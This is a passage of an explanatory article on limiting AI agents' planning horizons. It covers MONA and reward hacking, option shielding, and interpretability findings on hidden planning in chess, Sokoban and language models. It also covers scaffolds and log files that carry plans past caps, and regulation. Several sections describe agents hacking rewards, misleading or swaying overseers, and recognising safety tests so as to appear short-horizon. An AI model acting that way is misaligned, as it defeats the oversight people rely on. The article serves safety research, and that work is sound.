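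MONA's protection depends on what counts as one step. In the programming task, the model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that simply returns the expected answers. The researchers advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. If a designer applied MONA only to the top level of the five-level planner at the start of this section, each step the overseer approved would cover 80 primitive steps, and the lower levels would choose the details.

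Approval also has to come from the overseer's own judgement. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. A prediction market could cause a similar problem if traders noticed the hidden information and correctly predicted a high reward. An overseer who waited for the final result and passed it back as approval would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Even when the overseer judges for themselves, the agent has an incentive to mislead them about its current action, but no incentive to prepare a deception for later steps.

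Human judgement is expensive, so a practical system would probably have to learn to imitate it. Heath (2026) tried this with two classifiers in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it would lead to the hack, and the difference between them served as approval. The best run never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In data released with the original paper, MONA with perfect approval completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time, while agents with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time.

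Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent more useful or bring the hack back.

### Limiting risk within an option

A cap on time doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do before the time is up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how dangerous an option is before the agent starts it. A set of hand-written rules gives the probability that a single action is safe. An option's safety is the product of these probabilities over all its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. If every step is 99% safe, a 10-step option is about 90% safe and a 100-step option is about 37% safe.

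Because the duration is random, the calculation proceeds one step at a time:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

The option o takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, where it stops with probability β(s′). Any remaining risk counts only if the option continues. A network called a safety critic learns these risk values from experience, so the agent doesn't need a model of the environment.

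Ascari and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation gives a single correct answer after at most N rounds, where N is the option's maximum duration. Like the cap on reach, the proof requires a limit on how long options can last. If an option never stopped and was perfectly safe at every step, the equation would only require each successive state to have the same safety value, so any number from 0 to 1 would satisfy it.

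The agent then multiplies its preference for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it is equally inclined towards two options, one 90% safe and the other 10% safe. After the adjustment, it chooses the safer one 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10%. If both were 10% safe, the adjustment would change nothing. The method therefore makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't cap the risk.

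The researchers tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city in which each option takes the car to the next intersection. On one map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time, so it could fail to brake. Compared with a shield that checked one action at a time, the option shield reduced safety violations by 75% when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when the critic had learned beforehand. On a larger map with a long detour around a forbidden zone, agents with the option shield learned to reach the goal, while agents that chose single actions never did.

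These tests used correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and ready-made options. The calculation also ignores everything after the option ends, so an option still gets a high score if it safely brings the car to a place where the next move is likely to cause a crash. To cover a plan of several options, a designer would have to extend the calculation to the end of the plan.

### What a cap costs

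An agent with a short horizon gives up good long-range strategies along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go the reward is exactly right, and a cap would only have made the program weaker. In the programming test, where the reward was flawed, MONA produced better code than ordinary training. How much a cap hurts performance therefore depends partly on how far the designer can trust the reward.

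Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor the systems of early 2025 and correct reward hacking when they found it, rather than use MONA. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

A capped agent also has no reason of its own to avoid harm that occurs after the cap. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith observes that developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People also don't want an agent to finish a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. With a strict cap, someone else must check for such effects, or the designer must build in rules against particular actions.

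Whether these limits are acceptable depends on the work people want done. Carlsmith thinks that much AI safety research doesn't require systems with long-term goals. A system can look for bugs, run a short experiment or write a paper when its only goal is for people to judge the result well soon afterwards.

He also argues that short-horizon systems can help with some long projects. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes one step at a time and optimises only the reward for its latest proposal. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that really lead to the billion. In a hierarchical planner, the person would do part of the top level's job by judging which steps serve the distant goal. The system might reason about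 next year to make a good proposal, but it would gain nothing from having money or influence then.

Carlsmith considers several reasons for doubt:

- Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, even one step at a time. He notes that if the system learns only to make proposals look good, people get plans that fail, which is less dangerous than plans designed to seize power.
- Developers may not be able to give a system only short-term goals. MONA removes a reward for long-range scheming, for example, but doesn't guarantee that the trained network has no long-range aims.
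- People may easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. In a planner whose cap is just a number in its settings, this could be as simple as increasing T.
- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may simply work better.

He accepts that all these concerns are fair, but still thinks the short-horizon approach looks considerably safer where it works. He also expects strong commercial pressure toward longer horizons, because companies want systems that pursue goals such as maximizing profit over the coming year.

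## When the top level is not one the designer built

A designer can limit the top level's planning horizon only if they can find that level. This is easy in a hand-built stack of planners, but a system may also plan in parts that nobody designed to do so.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in an online discussion about agents that earn reward for a fixed time and then shut down. He disputed the proposer's view that developers already knew how to build such an agent, arguing that limiting the parts of a system that plan explicitly doesn't stop other parts from planning. His example was GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its horizon is one token by design, but it probably plans ahead internally, because working out the rest of a sentence helps it predict the next word.

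Another participant objected that this kind of training never rewards a model for accepting a loss now for a gain later. Demski agreed, but thought the data creates pressure to plan, since people plan when they write. He said a more obvious case would be a network that learns to predict the moves of a chess program that searches ahead.

### Levels learned inside a network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to Demski's example. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured squares in a set order. Some agents moved on a small grid, and others controlled a simulated ant. They then trained networks to predict each expert's next action and observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the square an expert was heading to.

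The networks learned to represent the targets anyway. The researchers trained probes to read the current target from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. On the grid, with four possible targets, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle ones. The researchers also learned a small correction to the middle layer for each target. Applying these corrections in order made the network complete tasks with 12 squares, although it was trained on tasks with only 6.

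Finally, they trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate such corrections without any labels. It held each correction until almost exactly when the agent reached a target, then switched to another. The result is close to a set of options with learned stopping rules. Control was still far from complete. When the researchers applied the "go to blue" correction partway through a run, the ant reached the blue square in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without it.

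A designer who inspected the original network would find that it outputs one action at a time and has no planning depth to reduce. However, the probes recovered only the current target, so they are not evidence that the network plans for later targets. The original network also supplied only the skills. The researchers added the metacontroller, the upper level that could combine those skills for new tasks.

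Evidence of complete plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without a world model or a planner. For each square of the board, they used probes to predict whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. They made the same predictions about pushing a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. By altering the activations that encoded a route, the researchers could steer the agent onto a different one.

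Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network of this type. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory and extends these into routes, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few moves, so another route can emerge. The design doesn't set a maximum route length.

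The chess program Leela Chess Zero offers a direct test of Demski's argument because it has an explicit search that a designer could shorten or switch off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network that proposes its moves still looks ahead without the search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests from the third move to the fifth and seventh, counting both players' moves. He used activation patching, which copies activations from a slightly altered position into the network's run on the original one. If patching the activations at the square of a future move makes the network less likely to choose the right move now, the network was using information about that future move. The effect depended heavily on the type of position. Probes could recover little information about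 the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, and Cruz places the network's limit near there.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of a chess network, reports that habits learned in training can override the network's internal look-ahead.

Researchers have found mostly short plans in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if a single internal representation causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that has settled on "accountant" should write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model usually did, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it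 more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models on rhyming couplets by changing the rhyme sound that each model had stored at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line with the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better, so the second condition was not met.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same kind of plan in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict that word from the activations at the break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Patching those activations redirected its rhyme up to 63% of the time and had almost no effect on the other two models, which used the last word of the first line instead. Judged by the probe results alone,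 all three would have appeared to plan from the break.

Other tests give similar results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning for rhymes and answers even in the smallest models it covers, and stronger signs in larger models and those trained to follow instructions. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small networks trained from scratch learned to plan three steps ahead through a graph, but their skill fell to almost nothing as the depth increased, and making the networks larger did not help.

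In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's computation before it starts writing reveals about its later decisions. The measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens when the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high for all four intermediate points when the model had to find a path through a graph. They use the measure only for comparisons and don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

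| Study | System | Main method | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Action predictors | Probes and corrections | Current target; no distance measured |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban agent | Probes and interventions | The rest of the level |
| Cruz | Chess network | Patching and probes | Seven moves, weakly |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Language models up to 14 billion parameters | Interventions on features | Two words, rarely more |
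| Ma and Rui | Language models up to 70 billion parameters | Probes and patching | About eight tokens, in one model |
| *The Depth Ceiling* | Small networks | Success on unseen graphs | Three steps |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small language models | Shared information | A few tokens or four path points, depending on the task |

No designer chose these distances. They depend on the task as much as on the network, and a probe finds only the kind of plan that researchers thought to look for. The short distances in language models may not last. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training supplies the correct next word even after the model makes a mistake, so it penalizes poor planning only slightly. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan.

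### Levels added around the model

A language model that plans only a few words ahead internally can still be part of an agent that works towards a distant goal. The agent combines the model with a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools it selects and returns the results to it. Whoever writes the scaffold can add planning levels without changing the model.

One common addition is a written plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a comparison of two agents on tasks that involve looking up and processing data. One wrote a complete plan at the start and revised it only when necessary, and the other reasoned afresh before every action. They were equally accurate, but the agent with the complete plan used only a third to a half as many tokens. Banning written plans longer than one step would therefore have increased token use without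 reducing accuracy. With or without a written plan, the user's request stays in force at every step, like a goal picture that never expires.

Delegation is another way to add a level. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents' plans, current methods can manage plans of 5 to 30 actions but not plans of 50 to 500 or more. Suppose a coordinating agent writes a plan with 20 tasks and hands each one to a sub-agent, which plans 20 actions. All 21 plans are short enough to check, but together they cover 400 actions. The survey warns that checking each agent separately isn't enough, since agents communicate and rely on one another's work.

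Notes can carry a plan from one model call or session to the next. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), an agent plays puzzle games and, after every action, records the action, the resulting board and a summary of its plan in a log file. The paper distinguishes the state the agent has accessed, meaning the text the model is currently reading, from the state it can access by opening its files. Limiting how much text the model reads at once restricts only the accessed state. If the log survives a restart, a new session can continue the old plan despite a cap on each run.

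These agents can also build planners. In one example, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed every logged action to check whether its coded model of the game predicted the right boards. *PRO-LONG* also describes an agent that writes a function to predict the next board, tests it against past moves, and searches through it for a plan. The function is a world model and the search is a planner, whose depth is a number in a program the agent wrote.

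Reports on the progress of AI agents often quote a "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR that is easy to confuse with reach. A time horizon of eight hours means that the agent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The agent may finish such a task in only 20 minutes, and it may do so by reacting to one error message after another, never predicting more than a few steps ahead. Conversely, an agent might plan a year ahead but fail in its first hour of work.

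The time horizon is therefore a measure of ability. Two agents with the same score could have very different reaches, and neither the score nor the reach shows how far into the future outcomes matter to an agent. A rising time horizon matters for caps in one way, because a more capable agent can do more within any given run budget.

### Levels in the training process

Even an agent whose objective covers a single step may end up acting for the long run, if the process that produces it selects for long-run results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

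| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects loses 0.5. With the discount factor set to zero, only the present reward counted, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

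They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still ignored the future. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own past cooperation, so the outer loop copied them. This supports the commenter on the button puzzle who expected selection among whole policies to favour cooperation.

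Agents sometimes cooperated without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, also with a discount factor of zero. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates just after cooperating, and this correlation makes it overestimate the value of cooperation. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior from its designed discount factor would have been wrong in those three runs.

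The researchers tried to fix this by moving every agent to a different copy of the environment after each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next, so the outer loop selects less strongly for cooperation. This brought cooperation down to nearly its usual level, except with small populations and very short intervals, where it still reached 20%. In a more realistic test with a simulated news recommender, selecting recommenders for accuracy led to faster and larger changes in users' interests, and moving them between copies did not prevent this.

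Participants in Demski's discussion debated a commercial version. Suppose a company runs a trading agent that counts only today's profit, and the company starts a new copy every morning. A type of agent that always leaves good positions for the next day's copy also inherits good positions. Its average daily profit could therefore be higher, which might lead the company to keep it. The objection is that any single copy would do better by using what it inherited and leaving nothing behind. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome depends on how the company compares agents. The generous type has the advantage if each type trades in its own market for months, but if the types take turns in one market, selfish agents profit from the positions that generous agents leave.

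Later training methods don't automatically prevent this. MONA, for example, limits what an agent optimises within a training run. If a developer trained ten agents with MONA and released the one with the best results after a year, that choice would still reward year-long effects. Choosing among ten candidates applies little selection pressure, but a company that repeats the process with every new version applies it many times.

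### Testing the horizon from outside

When nobody can determine the horizon from the design, a tester can change what happens after the cap and check whether the agent acts differently. An agent with a moving window of 10 steps should refuse the investment from the previous section, which costs 1 and pays 20 after 12 steps, but accept it if the payment comes at step 8. An agent that accepts both is responding to something beyond the cap, whether through a terminal value, a note or a level that nobody knew about. The offer at step 8 is a necessary control because an agent that refuses both may not have understood the offer.

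This test can miss a horizon stored in learned values. The corridor robot walks to the charger because its stored potentials already lead it there, and moving the charger's reward doesn't change its behavior until someone recalculates those potentials. A tester therefore has to retrain the agent with the altered payoffs, which also includes any outer selection loop in the test. Krueger and colleagues designed their prisoner's dilemma for this purpose. They note that a learner may fail to pursue a long-run incentive because it lacks capacity or training, so they kept the task simple enough that any learner able to respond to the incentive would do so. For a language-model agent, the test should cover the whole system, including its notes and sub-agents, and should include payoffs that arrive in a later session.

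In the discussion with Demski, the participant who doubted that GPT-3 would trade present losses for later gains proposed a test. The developer would insert long runs of a made-up word into the training text, so that after the first one in each run, the rest are easy to predict. A model that accepts a loss now for easy predictions later would predict the word more often than it occurs. Demski didn't see what this had to do with planning ahead. A model could plan a whole sentence just to predict the next word better, and it would show no preference for the made-up word. The test would detect a long objective horizon, but Demski was worried about reach.

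Finding reach generally requires looking inside the network, with interventions like those of Cruz and Ma and Rui. The two kinds of test complement each other, because a network can contain a plan that it doesn't act on. Neither is conclusive for a very capable agent, which might recognise a test and behave as if its horizon were short.

### Planning horizon in rules

Some regulatory proposals already use planning horizon as a criterion. In Science in 2024, Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, and four co-authors defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, partly because an agent that can recognise a safety test has reason to pass it.

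A hierarchical planner whose top level searches for the best ten-year plan would qualify under this definition, no matter how short its lower levels' plans are. The definition is harder to apply when nobody designed any part to prefer long-range plans, as with a scaffold of short tasks and shared notes, or an agent that emerged from repeated selection. It has no explicit rule for systems assembled from short-horizon parts.

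The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that providers of the most advanced models should consider when they look for sources of systemic risk, but it sets no threshold in steps or hours. Under the code, providers should also evaluate a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, so an evaluation could detect planning levels that a typical scaffold adds. But the code has no separate test for long-range behaviour that arises only from a combination of short-horizon parts, and its duties fall on the model's provider, even if another company writes the scaffold.
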